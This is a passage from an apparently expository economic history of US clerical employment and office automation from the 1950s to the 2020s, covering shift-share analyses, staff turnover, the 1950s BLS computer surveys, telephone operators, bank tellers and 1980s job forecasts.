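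The three parts sum to the total change in each industry, and the industry totals sum to the national change. Hunt and Hunt applied the method to 1972–1982, the only recent period for which they had consistent figures by both occupation and industry. Total employment grew by 21.1% in those years. The table gives their results, in thousands, for four large industries and for the whole economy.

| Industry | Clerks in 1972 | Clerks in 1982 | Overall growth | Industry growth | Staffing ratio |
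|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2,007 | 2,750 | +424 | +457 | −138 |
| Services | 3,691 | 5,473 | +781 | +605 | +396 |
| Retail trade | 2,099 | 2,840 | +444 | +45 | +252 |
| Public administration | 1,678 | 1,827 | +355 | −53 | −153 |
| All industries | 14,326 | 18,446 | +3,029 | +625 | +466 |

Of the 4.1 million additional clerks, about 74% came from overall growth, 15% from the faster growth of industries that employed many clerks, and 11% from higher staffing ratios. Hunt and Hunt concluded that economic growth was by far the most important influence on clerical employment.

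That conclusion holds for the 1970s but not for the 1950s and 1960s. If clerks had remained 12% of the workforce after 1950, their number would have risen by 2.3 million by 1970. It rose by 7 million, so about two-thirds of the increase came from their growing share of employment. The census figures cannot separate the effects of industry growth and changing staffing ratios on that share, because the Census Bureau had not reclassified occupations industry by industry.

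The rise in staffing ratios after 1972 may also have little to do with office work. The number of cashiers increased by 685,000 between 1972 and 1982, and most of them probably worked in shops, where the staffing ratio rose. Without cashiers, the number of clerks grew by about 26%, close to the 25.5% increase that overall growth and industry growth together would have produced in the whole clerical group. The comparison is rough, because leaving out cashiers would also change the industry effect, but it gives little sign that other clerks were becoming a larger share of the staff in a typical industry.

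The choice of years may also have raised the result. The country was in a deep recession in 1982, and manufacturers usually lay off production workers before office staff. Clerks then become a larger share of the remaining employees, even if the company has not hired any. In durable goods manufacturing, the staffing effect added 119,000 clerks while the industry effect subtracted 244,000.

Hunt and Hunt warned that the method does not identify causes. The staffing ratio is especially hard to interpret because it falls when a computer saves clerical labour and rises when each loan, sale or patient requires more paperwork. An unchanged ratio could mean that neither happened, or that both happened and cancelled out.

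### Finance and insurance

Finance invested early and heavily in computers, so if they reduced the need for clerks anywhere, the reduction should be visible there. Total employment in the industry grew by about 44% between 1972 and 1982. If clerks had remained the same share of employment, their number would have grown from 2,007,000 to 2,888,000. The actual number in 1982 was 2,750,000, which is 138,000 lower.

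Clerks fell from about 46% of employees in finance to 44%, leaving the industry with roughly 5% fewer clerks than it would otherwise have had. Hunt and Hunt took this as evidence that technology was reducing the need for clerical work. But growth in the economy and in the industry added more than six times as many clerks as the decline in their share removed.

Most of the expansion came from outside insurance. Between 1958 and 1980 employment rose by 155% in banking and 64% in insurance, compared with 60% in all industries. Insurers were among the first to computerise routine office work, and their workforce grew at about the same pace as employment overall.

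Productivity figures make it less clear how much labour computers saved. Between 1958 and 1983, output per hour rose more slowly in banking, insurance and credit agencies than in private business as a whole, and in insurance it fell after 1977. It should have risen quickly if computers had saved a great deal of labour, because so many employees in the industry were clerks. Meanwhile, investment per employee in finance and insurance grew about five times as much as the average after 1966–67, though the figures do not separate computers from other equipment.

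Hunt and Hunt could not resolve this puzzle. A bank's output is hard to measure, and an improvement such as a faster answer to a customer's question may not appear in the statistics. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics had built an index for banking that counted the services banks provided, and it too showed productivity growing slightly more slowly than average from 1967 to 1980.

Employment figures alone cannot show how much labour computers saved. The number of clerks in finance rose by 37% in the decade. If computers cut the labour per transaction by 5%, the number of transactions must have risen by 44% to produce that increase. If they cut it by 20%, transactions must have risen by 71%. Since the number of clerks is the same in both cases, a forecaster who concluded from it that computers had little effect might badly misjudge the effect of the next machine.

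### Why offices had more work to do

Cheaper processing can increase the volume of work in several ways. One is by lowering prices, which can raise demand. But as Hunt and Hunt point out, a firm whose costs have fallen can instead produce the same amount at a higher profit.

Computers also made some services possible for the first time. By 1958 an airline or hotel chain could store its reservations in a central computer, and a clerk in one city could answer a traveller's question about a vacancy within seconds. A forecast that only subtracts the labour saved on existing services leaves out the clerks who will sell and support new ones. Hunt and Hunt thought some forecasters of their time had made this mistake by assuming a revolution in office technology but no change in demand.

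Offices also wanted more information about the business they already had. According to Paschell and Willis, companies installed computers partly to handle more complicated data and produce additional and more timely reports. Berkeley had similarly promised the actuaries in 1947 that the machines would allow calculations they could "now only dream of doing". Some of this work needed no extra clerks, since a computer could run another report from the same cards. But new reports often needed new data, which someone had to collect, punch and check.

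These accounts show that the mechanism existed, but, as in the punched-card period, no one appears to have measured it. Several other factors can explain much of the growth in *V*.

Much of the expansion was in services whose growth had little to do with office machines. Hospital employment tripled between 1958 and 1980, as the population aged and government programmes extended medical insurance to retired and poor people. State and local government, including education, more than doubled its workforce and was the largest employer of clerks in the country. Schools hired about 200,000 more teachers' aides between 1950 and 1980, and the census counted them as clerical workers.

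Computers may also have saved less labour than their buyers expected. In 1981 John Leslie King and Kenneth Kraemer argued that the total cost of computing was rising even as machines became cheaper, because companies needed more people to write software, maintain systems and manage data. They cited evidence that maintaining a system for a year cost at least 20% as much as developing it. If that was typical, companies offset part of the labour they saved in the accounts department by hiring in the computer department, where many of the new employees were not clerks.

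Slow adoption is a good explanation for clerical growth in the 1950s, when there was about one large or medium computer for every 9,000 clerks. It is less convincing for the 1960s, at least in insurance, where most office staff worked for companies with computers by 1963. But many of those companies still used their computers for only some of the work the machines could do, so slow adoption could have kept limiting the labour savings for years after the first computer arrived.

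The effect of the supply of women workers is harder to assess. About 27% of employed women worked in clerical jobs in 1950 and more than 35% in 1980, while the number of women in paid work was also rising. If this growing supply kept clerical wages low, employers would have had less reason to replace clerks and could have afforded more of them. Hunt and Hunt asked whether the two trends were a coincidence but did not study the supply of labour. The early experience of insurers suggests that demand for clerks rose first. According to Yates, Metropolitan Life had been short of clerks since before the Second World War, which was one of its reasons for buying a computer.

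## What happened to the workers whose tasks were automated

The number of clerks doubled between 1960 and 1980, but that total does not show what happened to individual clerks. It could have doubled even if thousands had lost their jobs, as long as employers hired enough others. Forecasts of job loss often merge three outcomes that can happen separately: a task disappears, an occupation shrinks, or a person loses a job.

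When tabulators began to print their totals, operators stopped copying numbers from dials but still had the job of running the machines. The occupation later shrank, from 27,000 tabulating machine operators in 1960 to 3,000 in 1980. That fall does not show how many operators were displaced, meaning that they lost a job because of the technology. Many would have retired, resigned or changed jobs anyway over those twenty years.

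Automation can also eliminate jobs before anyone is hired for them. For the 1960 census, five electronic machines read microfilmed forms and copied the data to magnetic tape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960) includes the Census Bureau's estimate that older methods would have required 2,000 clerks for this work. A task-based forecast would count 2,000 lost jobs, but no clerk lost a job because the Census Bureau never hired these clerks.

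### How turnover absorbs a cut

Suppose an office has 100 clerks, 20% of them leave each year, and a new computer makes 30 of the posts unnecessary. If the employer hires no one in the first year, 80 clerks remain at the end of it. Another 16 leave in the second year, and the employer fills six of those vacancies. The office then has 70 clerks, and the employer has cut 30% of the posts without dismissing anyone.

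The loss falls on people who would have applied for jobs at the office. Over the two years, the office hires six clerks instead of the 40 it would have hired without the computer. From the third year it hires 14 a year instead of 20, a permanent 30% drop in openings.

If an office hires nobody, the number of years it needs to make a cut is ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *q*), where *c* is the share of posts to cut and *q* is the share of clerks who leave each year. For a 30% cut, the results are:

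| Clerks leaving each year | Years needed without hiring |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 |

Employers in the 1950s usually had plenty of warning. Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, found that companies took nearly three years on average to go from first studying a large computer to running it normally. Three years without hiring would reduce a staff by 49% if a fifth of the remaining workers left each year, and by 27% if a tenth did.

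A large employer can also move surplus clerks to other departments. If the 100 clerks work in an office of 2,000 with the same turnover throughout, the other departments have about 380 vacancies a year. Thirty clerks would fill only 8% of them.

Both methods depend on people continuing to leave. Workers tend to hold on to their jobs in a recession, and if the leaving rate falls from 20% to 10%, the same cut takes about twice as long. An employer that needs the savings sooner may then turn to layoffs, even though the computer and the tasks have not changed.

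### One insurer's 198 clerks

In 1955 the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied a large, unnamed life insurer whose situation was close to the worked example. The company's clerical staff turned over completely about every five years.

The computer replaced most of the punched-card machines in the sections that kept a running inventory of the company's policies. These sections processed about 850,000 policy transactions a month and had 198 employees, 189 of them women. The company expected to need 85 people there after the change, a cut of 57%.

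The company had moved, or was due to move, 133 of the original 198 workers to other jobs, and 126 of those 133 were women. Another 56 stayed in the sections on work that did not involve the computer, and nine joined the computer staff. The company dismissed nobody because of the change and offered nobody a lower-paid job. Its personnel officers asked each person in an interview which job they would prefer.

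These transfers were easier than they would have been at most employers. The home office had 15 other punched-card sections that needed similar skills, so most people needed only brief training. The company had also been short of clerks for 15 years, which Yates notes was common among insurers. Some of the transfers had not happened when the study ended, so for those clerks the only evidence is the company's promise.

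The average salary in the sections was due to rise from $3,700 to $4,200 a year. The company was removing mainly low-paid posts, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay changed. Of the 36 people who earned about $3,000, for example, it was moving 30 elsewhere.

The new work also went to different people. Women had made up 95% of the sections' staff but held only eight of the 20 jobs operating the computer and related equipment. The supervisor and all four computer operators and assistant operators were men.

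### Twenty offices with new computers

Weinberg directed the Bureau's broader survey of 20 private offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. Seven belonged to insurers, and most of the others to manufacturers, utilities and transport companies. Investigators interviewed managers and union officials. They also used personnel records from 18 of the offices to follow 2,808 people in the units whose work went to the computer. The records ran from six months before installation to a year after it.

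| Situation a year after installation | Number | Share of those under 45 | Share of those 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 49% | 68% |
| Different position in the same unit | 552 | 21% | 14% |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 2% | 1% |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 10% | 9% |
| Quit | 328 | 15% | 1% |
| Retired or died | 42 | 0.1% | 6% |
| On leave | 35 | 2% | 0.2% |
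| Discharged | 13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.4% | 0% |

Employment in these units fell by about 25%, or roughly 700 jobs, yet the companies laid off only nine people. Another 418 left the companies in other ways and 331 transferred out of the units, so the companies must have filled few of the vacancies. The leaving rate works out at about 10% a year, half the rate at the 1955 insurer. Turnover alone would not have cut employment this much in the time available, so transfers mattered almost as much.

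Among workers who stayed with their companies, 67% were in the same grade a year after the computer was installed, 31% had risen and just over 1% had fallen. Some of the promotions would have happened without a computer. Many companies kept workers on their old salary when moving them to a lower grade. One insurer transferred a tabulating machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower, at the same pay.

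Some employees lost standing, and perhaps future promotion, in ways that figures on employment and pay do not show. About 5% of supervisors moved to routine clerical or machine work. Some companies had trouble finding posts for the other supervisors without blocking the promotion of people already in the departments they would join.

The effect varied by task. Of the 85 people who had sorted, routed and filed papers, fewer than a quarter still did that work a year after the computer was installed, and almost a quarter had left their companies. About 73% of those who had worked at keyboards or keypunches still did so, because people still had to enter information into the computer.

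Across the 20 offices, 915 people worked in the new computer units, more than the roughly 700 posts that disappeared from the affected units in the first year. The new staff were also preparing to computerise other work, which would remove more clerical posts later. Only 52 of the 915 came from the affected units, so comparing total jobs gained and lost understates the risk to the clerks. Women held about 10% of the new jobs, compared with more than half of the jobs in the affected units. The typical programmer or planner was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education who had previously worked in accounting or a related field.

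The survey is strong evidence that companies could introduce large computers without mass layoffs, but the conditions were favourable. The companies were among the largest in the country, most were in growing industries, and the economy was doing well. The affected units employed only about 5% of the staff in a typical office, so many other departments could absorb the displaced workers. The survey did not compare these offices with similar ones that had no computers. It also stopped a year after installation. One company whose business later shrank laid off people at the end of 1958 whose work had gone to the computer.

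The study also did not track people after they left their companies. Three-quarters of those who left had quit, and Weinberg presumed that many were young women who quit to become housewives. A few reportedly left because they disliked their new positions, but the companies did not say how many. Personnel records could not show whether the others found better jobs, worse jobs or none.

### Temporary staff and people never hired

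To protect permanent employees, companies gave other workers less protection. Several filled vacancies during the changeover with temporary workers, often married women, whom they could let go when a permanent clerk needed the post. Others cut part-time jobs or asked existing staff to work overtime. One insurer planned further uses for its computer, so it transferred women, and men likely to be drafted into the military, to the units that would lose work next, assuming they would not stay long.

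*Impact of Office Automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) covers an early conversion of the agency's work. In 1994 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported on a later modernisation programme. The agency expected that it would no longer need more than 24,000 workers in their current jobs, but promised that no career employee would lose a job. It planned to retrain and reassign staff, encourage some to leave early, fill certain posts only for fixed terms, and hire fewer seasonal workers. The auditors also found that the agency was reassigning people without knowing what staff it would need or what skills its employees had, so workers who were kept on might not get suitable jobs.

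Nobody knows how many people would have worked in the 20 offices without the computers. Total office employment at the 17 companies with figures rose by an average of 7% between December 1953 and December 1957, while the number of clerical workers in the country rose by about 15%. In an office of 4,000, that difference would be 320 jobs. The difference may overstate the effect of computers, because four of the offices shrank mainly due to business conditions and the national figures cover a different mix of industries.

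Even with an exact number, we would not know who missed out. A young woman who would have joined an insurer in 1956 may have found a similar job across the street, taken a worse one or stayed at home. An employer's records show none of these outcomes. To find them, researchers have to compare whole local labour markets, as they now try to do for young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

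The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross made such a comparison in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). In a manual telephone exchange, an operator asked for the number and connected the two lines by plugging in a cord. After an exchange converted to dialling, mechanical switches controlled by the caller's dial made the connection. The exchange still needed operators for calls that the local equipment could not connect, but far fewer than before.

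Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised more than half of the US telephone network. It converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just converted with cities that had not yet done so. A national slump or a general trend in women's work would affect both groups, but the loss of local operator jobs would appear only after a city converted.

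Most of the telephone operator jobs held by young women disappeared when a city switched to dialling. But the young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than those in cities that had not switched. More of them worked as secretaries or in other clerical work, which was expanding. More also worked in lower-skilled services such as restaurants, where they may have had lower pay or poorer prospects than operators. The employment rate does not show this difference because it counts both groups as employed.

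The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers matched the records using family trees compiled by genealogists. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were more likely than other operators to be in lower-paid occupations or to have no job.

This result does not necessarily contradict Weinberg's finding that existing staff were largely protected, because the two studies measured different things. Weinberg's personnel records covered only the first year after installation and only people who stayed with the company, whereas the censuses also included women who had left. An insurer could also move a tabulating clerk to similar work in another department, while a converted exchange had few other posts for a switchboard operator. Changing jobs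 was also much harder in the 1930s than in the 1950s because of the Depression.

The two results also differ on who was harmed. In the computer offices, the burden fell mainly on temporary staff and possible recruits, whereas in the telephone exchanges, later recruits found other work and the lasting harm fell on experienced women. These effects do not appear in the national count of operators, which rose from 363,000 in 1950 to 434,000 in 1970 while more exchanges were switching to dialling.

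### Looking for office work in 1931 and 1932

*Women Who Work in Offices* (Byrne 1935), a Women's Bureau survey, gives some idea of what a clerk faced if she did lose her job. It covered 4,331 women who applied for office work through employment agencies in six cities between 1931 and the spring of 1932. Most were out of work, more than half were under 25, and the median wage in their present or last job was $23 a week.

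Nearly half of those who gave the length of their unemployment had been out of work for less than three months, and about one in eight for a year or more. This last share rose steadily with age.

| Age | Out of work less than 3 months | Out of work a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 57% | 7% |
| 20–24 | 51% | 10% |
| 25–29 | 45% | 14% |
| 30–39 | 37% | 20% |
| 40 and over | 22% | 26% |

The last group contains only 76 women, but Byrne found a similar pattern in each city. Long experience did not seem to help. About one in six of the women who had spent ten years or more in office work had been unemployed for at least a year, compared with one in ten of those with five to ten years. The more experienced women were mostly the older ones, so the survey cannot separate the effect of experience from that of age. Education made little difference.

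Married women also appeared to stay unemployed longer than single women, and more than three in ten had been out of work for at least a year. Part of that difference came from Atlanta, where many of the applicants were married and unemployment lasted longer for single women too. In Chicago, about a fifth of the married women had been out of work for at least a year.

The survey does not show how many of these women had lost their jobs to machines, because it was taken during the Depression and its results do not identify the causes of unemployment. The results also understate how long the women would eventually be out of work, since most were still looking, and they omit anyone who had given up on the agencies. They are useful here for comparing women who faced the same bad labour market.

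Seniority rules and company promises made older clerks the least likely to lose a job when a large office bought a computer. In the 18 offices that supplied records, none of the 644 employees aged 45 or over was among those laid off. But the comparison above suggests that an older clerk without that protection could expect a longer search for work than a younger one, at least in a slump. Total clerical employment does not show her loss if another employer hires a younger clerk, because the count stays the same. Lost openings for recruits and temporary staff are missing from the total for the same reason.

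## Clerical jobs after word processors and personal computers, 1980 to the present

Clerical work stopped growing as a share of American employment around 1980. Dillender and Forsythe's *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022) found that office and administrative support jobs rose from less than 12% of employment in 1950 to nearly 17% in 1980. This group excludes cashiers, so its peak is lower than the one in five in Hunt and Hunt's figures. *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, reports that the share had returned to its 1950s level by 2019. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay on the blog Forked Lightning, uses a narrower definition and reports a fall from 12.7% of workers in 1980 to 6.8% in 2022.

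The number of clerks did not fall in the same way. The 1980 census counted 16.9 million people in administrative support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that the group will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, between 2025 and 2035, which implies about 18.8 million jobs in 2025. That is slightly more than in 1980, although the later figure counts a person with two jobs twice and uses a different classification. Total employment grew by about 70% over the same period, so there would now be about 29 million clerks if they had kept their 17% share.

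The hypothetical forecaster from the earlier periods comes close for 1980 to 2025. Assuming that labour per unit of work falls by 30% and that the volume of work grows by 70%, in line with total employment, the forecaster predicts 19% more clerks (0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19). The counted increase was about 11%. Similar assumptions made the forecasts starting from 1900, 1920 and 1960 far too low, because the volume of work must have grown much faster than population or employment in those periods. After 1980, either that extra growth slowed or the machines saved more labour, but we cannot tell which from the employment figures.

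### Typists, file clerks and secretaries

The totals hide large differences between occupations. The table's 1980 figures are Hunt and Hunt's converted census counts. The later figures come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics tables published in August 2026, *Fastest declining occupations* and *Occupations with the largest job declines*. All figures are in thousands, and comparisons with 1980 are approximate because definitions changed.

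| Occupation | 1980 | 2025 | Change | Projection for 2035 | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and switchboard operators | 315 | 39 | −88% | 29 | −26.2% |
| File clerks | 316 | 76 | −76% | 64 | −15.8% |
| Keypunch operators, later data entry keyers | 382 | 132 | −65% | 98 | −25.5% |
| Bank tellers | 476 | 339 | −29% | 295 | −13.2% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 218 | 160 | −27% | 134 | −15.9% |
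| Receptionists | 537 | 948 | +76% | 932 | −1.7% |

Typing jobs have almost disappeared. The government's household survey found 282,000 people working full time as word processors and typists in 2000 and 183,000 in 2006, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series. By 2025 there were 40,400 such jobs, even counting part-time ones, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 26,500 for 2035.

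There were still 2.1 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024, down from 3.5 million in 2004, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, an Associated Press report (Savage, 2026). The Bureau expects the number outside legal, medical and executive offices to fall a further 6% by 2035. But it expected the number of medical secretaries to grow by 4% by 2034, because health care is expanding. Medical secretaries do many of the same tasks as other secretaries, so the difference comes mainly from the volume of work, *V*.

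The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2035 are a poor guide to how AI could affect employment. The Bureau assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment that year. It adjusts for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a long-term change. It warns that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

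### Where the tasks went

The Bureau also publishes its analysts' reasons for expecting each occupation to grow or shrink. These reasons are judgements rather than measurements, but they help explain how clerks lost tasks that earlier machines had not taken over.

Managers and professionals took over much of the typing and filing. Someone still had to type each page on a word processor, but once managers and professionals had their own computers, they could type their own letters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in typist jobs partly to the spread of typing skills, and the decline in file clerk jobs to digital records that other staff can file and find themselves.

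When managers start typing their own letters, typists' work can fall by far more than the labour saved. Suppose a manager spends 10 minutes dictating a letter and a typist spends 30 minutes typing it. If the manager later types it alone in 25 minutes, the office saves 15 of its 40 minutes, or 38%, but the typist loses all 30 minutes of work. A forecaster who asked only whether a machine could do the typing would have rated this task's exposure as low, because a person still had to type.

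Keypunch operators lost work when organisations began capturing data at its source. Scanners can now read printed text, mobile devices record information where it is collected, and smart meters send readings automatically. A forecaster in 1960 might reasonably have counted keypunching among the new jobs that computers created. The number of keypunch operators more than doubled over the next twenty years, then fell by about two-thirds.

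Customers took over other tasks. Passengers check in for flights on a phone or at a kiosk, and bank customers open accounts online. A traveller who types a name and a date into an airline's website does the booking and data entry that a reservations clerk once did. Occupational statistics do not include this labour because nobody pays for it.

Some tasks disappeared along with paper. A paper document can be in only one place at a time, so offices made copies, and clerks had to file them, carry them and keep them consistent. The insurer with 14 files on each policy needed people to make the same change in several of them. A shared digital record removes most of that work, so no machine has to file or carry paper in the clerks' place. The Bureau expects the spread of paperless offices to reduce the number of office machine operators, and electronic signatures to reduce the need for couriers.

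Employers have also moved some office work abroad. Savage describes an executive assistant in El Salvador who works remotely for a software company, through a firm that places Latin American assistants mainly with US technology businesses. A job moved abroad in this way would look the same in American employment figures as one lost to software.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Cash machines could do much of a teller's routine work. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller. In 1977, Citibank began a $50 million push to install the machines, although many customers at first preferred to queue for a teller.

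Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the country rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015). The number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a Conversable Economist blog post on figures that the economist James Bessen collected, gives the spread of bank branches as a major reason.

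The economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, found that the average branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, while the number of urban branches grew by over 40%. Banks opened more branches both because cash machines made them cheaper to run and because deregulation allowed it, and Autor's figures do not separate the two causes. Banks also began to use tellers to sell credit cards, loans and investments.

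Banks might have employed more tellers without cash machines, even though the stable number of tellers has become a popular argument against fears of automation. The number of tellers grew by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1980, but by only 0.3% a year from 1985 to 2002. If growth had slowed only to 2%, there would have been about 700,000 tellers in 2002, 170,000 more than there were. Nobody knows what the growth rate would have been without cash machines.

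The number of tellers then fell. Oks gives 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. The Bureau's broader count, which includes part-time jobs, was 339,200 in 2025, about 36% below the 2002 figure.

Oks attributes the fall in teller jobs after 2010 to the smartphone. Cash machines don't explain it, because they had already spread about as far as they would. Nor does the financial crisis, because banks had roughly as many tellers in 2010 as before it. Mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since its peak in 2009. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, also attributes branch closures largely to digital banking.

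Phones convincingly explain the later branch closures, but the cause of the earlier cuts in full-time tellers is still uncertain. According to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, the country had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. Yet full-time tellers fell by 29% between 2010 and 2016, so banks must at first have cut them within branches. Phones could have caused those cuts by reducing visits, but better cash machines could have caused them too. The Bureau cites both mobile apps and enhanced cash machines among its reasons for expecting further decline.

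A forecaster who predicted in 1985 that cash machines would reduce the number of tellers would have looked wrong for 25 years. The number then fell, at least partly because of a device that did not exist in 1985.

### What office software did to jobs after 2007

Dillender and Forsythe studied office support jobs in a period when most offices had long had computers and employers were asking clerks to use more software. They analysed more than eight million online advertisements for these jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They measured technology by counting the kinds of software, such as spreadsheets, that each advertisement mentioned.

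Employers that asked for more software also asked for more education and experience. Each additional technology was associated with about 0.2 more years of required experience, or 0.12 years in comparisons of advertisements for the same job title at the same firm. Among firms that had asked for no software in 2007 or 2010, education requirements rose sharply in the year a firm first asked for software and stayed higher afterwards.

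The jobs became broader too. Advertisements that mentioned more software listed more legal, accounting, research and writing tasks. They also listed more typing and record-keeping, so there was little sign that employers had dropped the routine tasks. But advertisements do not show how long each task takes, and a clerk may spend far less time typing even if it is still listed.

Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. A booming city might both buy more software and create more jobs, so they did not simply compare areas by the software in local advertisements. Instead they predicted each area's adoption from national software trends and its earlier mix of jobs. They report effects for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much adoption typically differed between areas:

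| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Employment in office support | −1.0 percentage point |
| Share of the whole population in work | +1.0 percentage point |
| Wages of office support workers with degrees | more than +3% |
| Wages of other workers with degrees | −1% |
| Wages of other workers without degrees | −4% |

The software raised total local employment, with all of the gains going to college-educated women, but office support jobs declined. If both effects are treated as shares of the adult population, an area with 100,000 adults would lose 1,000 office support jobs while total employment rose by 1,000, so other occupations would have to gain 2,000. If the same thing happened everywhere, clerical employment would fall nationally even though the software modestly raised total employment in each place.

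The study does not show that this happened everywhere. A comparison between areas misses any effect that all of them share. Some of one area's gain may also be another area's loss, for example if firms with better software win customers from firms elsewhere. Adding up the local results therefore would not give the national effect. The results also come from years after the largest changes in typing and filing.

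Dillender and Forsythe expected the clerical share of employment to stabilise as the remaining work became less routine. The Bureau projects a further fall, from about 11% of jobs in 2025 to just over 10% in 2035.

### How much of the change happened inside occupations

Clerks can stop doing a task while keeping their job title, and employment counts don't show this change. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) measured such changes in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* by counting words linked to different kinds of task in 4.2 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Boston Globe* between 1960 and 2000. The words for routine mental work included "bookkeeping", "calculating" and "correcting".

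Such words fell from 1.01 per thousand in the early 1960s to 0.57 in the late 1990s. Words for routine manual tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.08, while words for dealing with people, such as "advising" and "negotiating", rose from 4.93 to 7.48.

To find out where the change came from, the researchers split it into two parts. Write *w* for an occupation's share of employment and *T* for how often its advertisements mention a kind of task, with 0 for 1960 and 1 for the later date. For each occupation:

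- **Change within the occupation:** *w*0 × (*T*1 − *T*0). This is the change that would have occurred if the occupation had kept its 1960 share of employment.
- **Change between occupations:** (*w*1 − *w*0) × *T*1. This is the change that comes from the occupation growing or shrinking relative to others.

Summed across occupations, the first part accounted for 91% of the fall in routine mental tasks and 94% of the fall in routine manual ones. Mentions of routine mental tasks fell faster in advertisements for office clerks than in others, while mentions of tasks involving other people rose at about the average pace.

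The result depends on how finely one divides occupations, because a broad category can seem to change from within when one job title in it is replacing another. When Atalay and colleagues used individual job titles, the typical share of change within occupations fell from 91% to 68%. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) extended the period back to 1950 and again found that a substantial part of the change took place within narrowly defined titles.

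Newspaper advertisements are an imperfect record because they describe new openings rather than existing jobs and don't measure the hours spent on each task. The standard alternative, the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, described the tasks and requirements of each job but was worse at showing change, because its editors left many entries unchanged between the 1977 and 1991 editions. Across occupations, the mathematics scores in the two editions had a correlation of 0.98.

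A forecast that starts from a list of a job's tasks assumes that those tasks will stay the same. It may correctly identify the tasks that machines will take over and still predict too large a fall in employment, because employers give the same workers other things to do. It can also predict too small a fall if other workers take over the remaining tasks.

### Why the fall came so late

General Electric put its payroll on a computer in 1954, but the clerical share of employment did not peak until 1980. One reason for the delay was that mainframes depended on clerks to prepare their data and to file, post or consult the printouts.

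Personal computers were cheap enough to put on individual desks, and secretaries received them quickly. According to figures cited by Dillender and Forsythe, the share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989. The number of secretaries, typists and stenographers fell by only about a fifth between 1980 and 2004, from 4.7 million to roughly 3.7 million. The number of secretaries then fell by 40% in the next twenty years. The faster decline came long after most secretaries had computers, which suggests that the spread of computers among secretaries did not determine when their jobs disappeared.

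A computer on a secretary's desk mostly made the secretary faster. The larger losses came only once the people secretaries worked for had computers and were able and willing to use them. Losses in other clerical jobs depended on customers having computers or phones, and sometimes on new laws. Brookings notes that a 2003 act of Congress helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone. A forecaster who based the diffusion term, *d*, on clerks' own use of computers would have expected the decline sooner than it came.

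Clerks' share of all workers was already rising more slowly in the 1970s, before personal computers were common in offices, so the computers cannot explain why the growth began to slow. In 1986, the National Research Council panel on women's employment expected the slowdown to continue for another ten years. Personal computers probably helped turn the slowdown into a long decline in that share, but the evidence for this is mostly that the decline coincided with their spread.

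The declines were fairly gradual once they began. The number of secretaries fell by about 2.5% a year between 2004 and 2024, and the number of full-time tellers fell by almost 6% a year between 2010 and 2022. If 10% of secretaries leave each year, employers can reduce their number by 2.5% by leaving one vacancy in four unfilled. Unemployment among office and administrative workers was 4.0% in June 2026, up from 3.6% a year earlier but still below the rate for all workers (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). This is consistent with employers cutting jobs mainly by leaving vacancies unfilled, although the unemployment rate doesn't count former clerks who have stopped looking for work or taken worse jobs.

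## Forecasts made in the 1980s compared with what happened

In 1982 clerical employment fell for the first time in about 25 years. The country was in its deepest recession since the 1930s, but word processors and personal computers were also arriving in offices. Several research groups tried to forecast how the machines would affect clerical jobs. Hunt and Hunt reviewed four of these forecasts in 1986 and explained how each one worked, so we can check the individual steps as well as the final numbers.

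### Bank and insurance clerks to 2000

The forecast closest to today's task-based method came from J. David Roessner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their *Impact of Office Automation on Office Workers* (1984), a report for the Department of Labor, covered clerks in banking and insurance. The team thought official job descriptions tied each job too closely to the equipment of the day. It therefore described clerical work by six functions: input, processing, output, database work, communications and monitoring. Typing a letter and keying in a figure, for example, both counted as input. The forecast then took five steps:

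1. Predict which office technologies would arrive by 2000, and poll eight experts from each industry, in two rounds, on how work would change.
2. Estimate how much time each group of clerks spent on each function, mainly from published sources.
3. Estimate how much of that time the technology would save by 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000. Team members made estimates, discussed them and estimated again.
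4. Extend each industry's past growth in a straight line to get the future amount of work.
5. Calculate how many clerks the industry would need.

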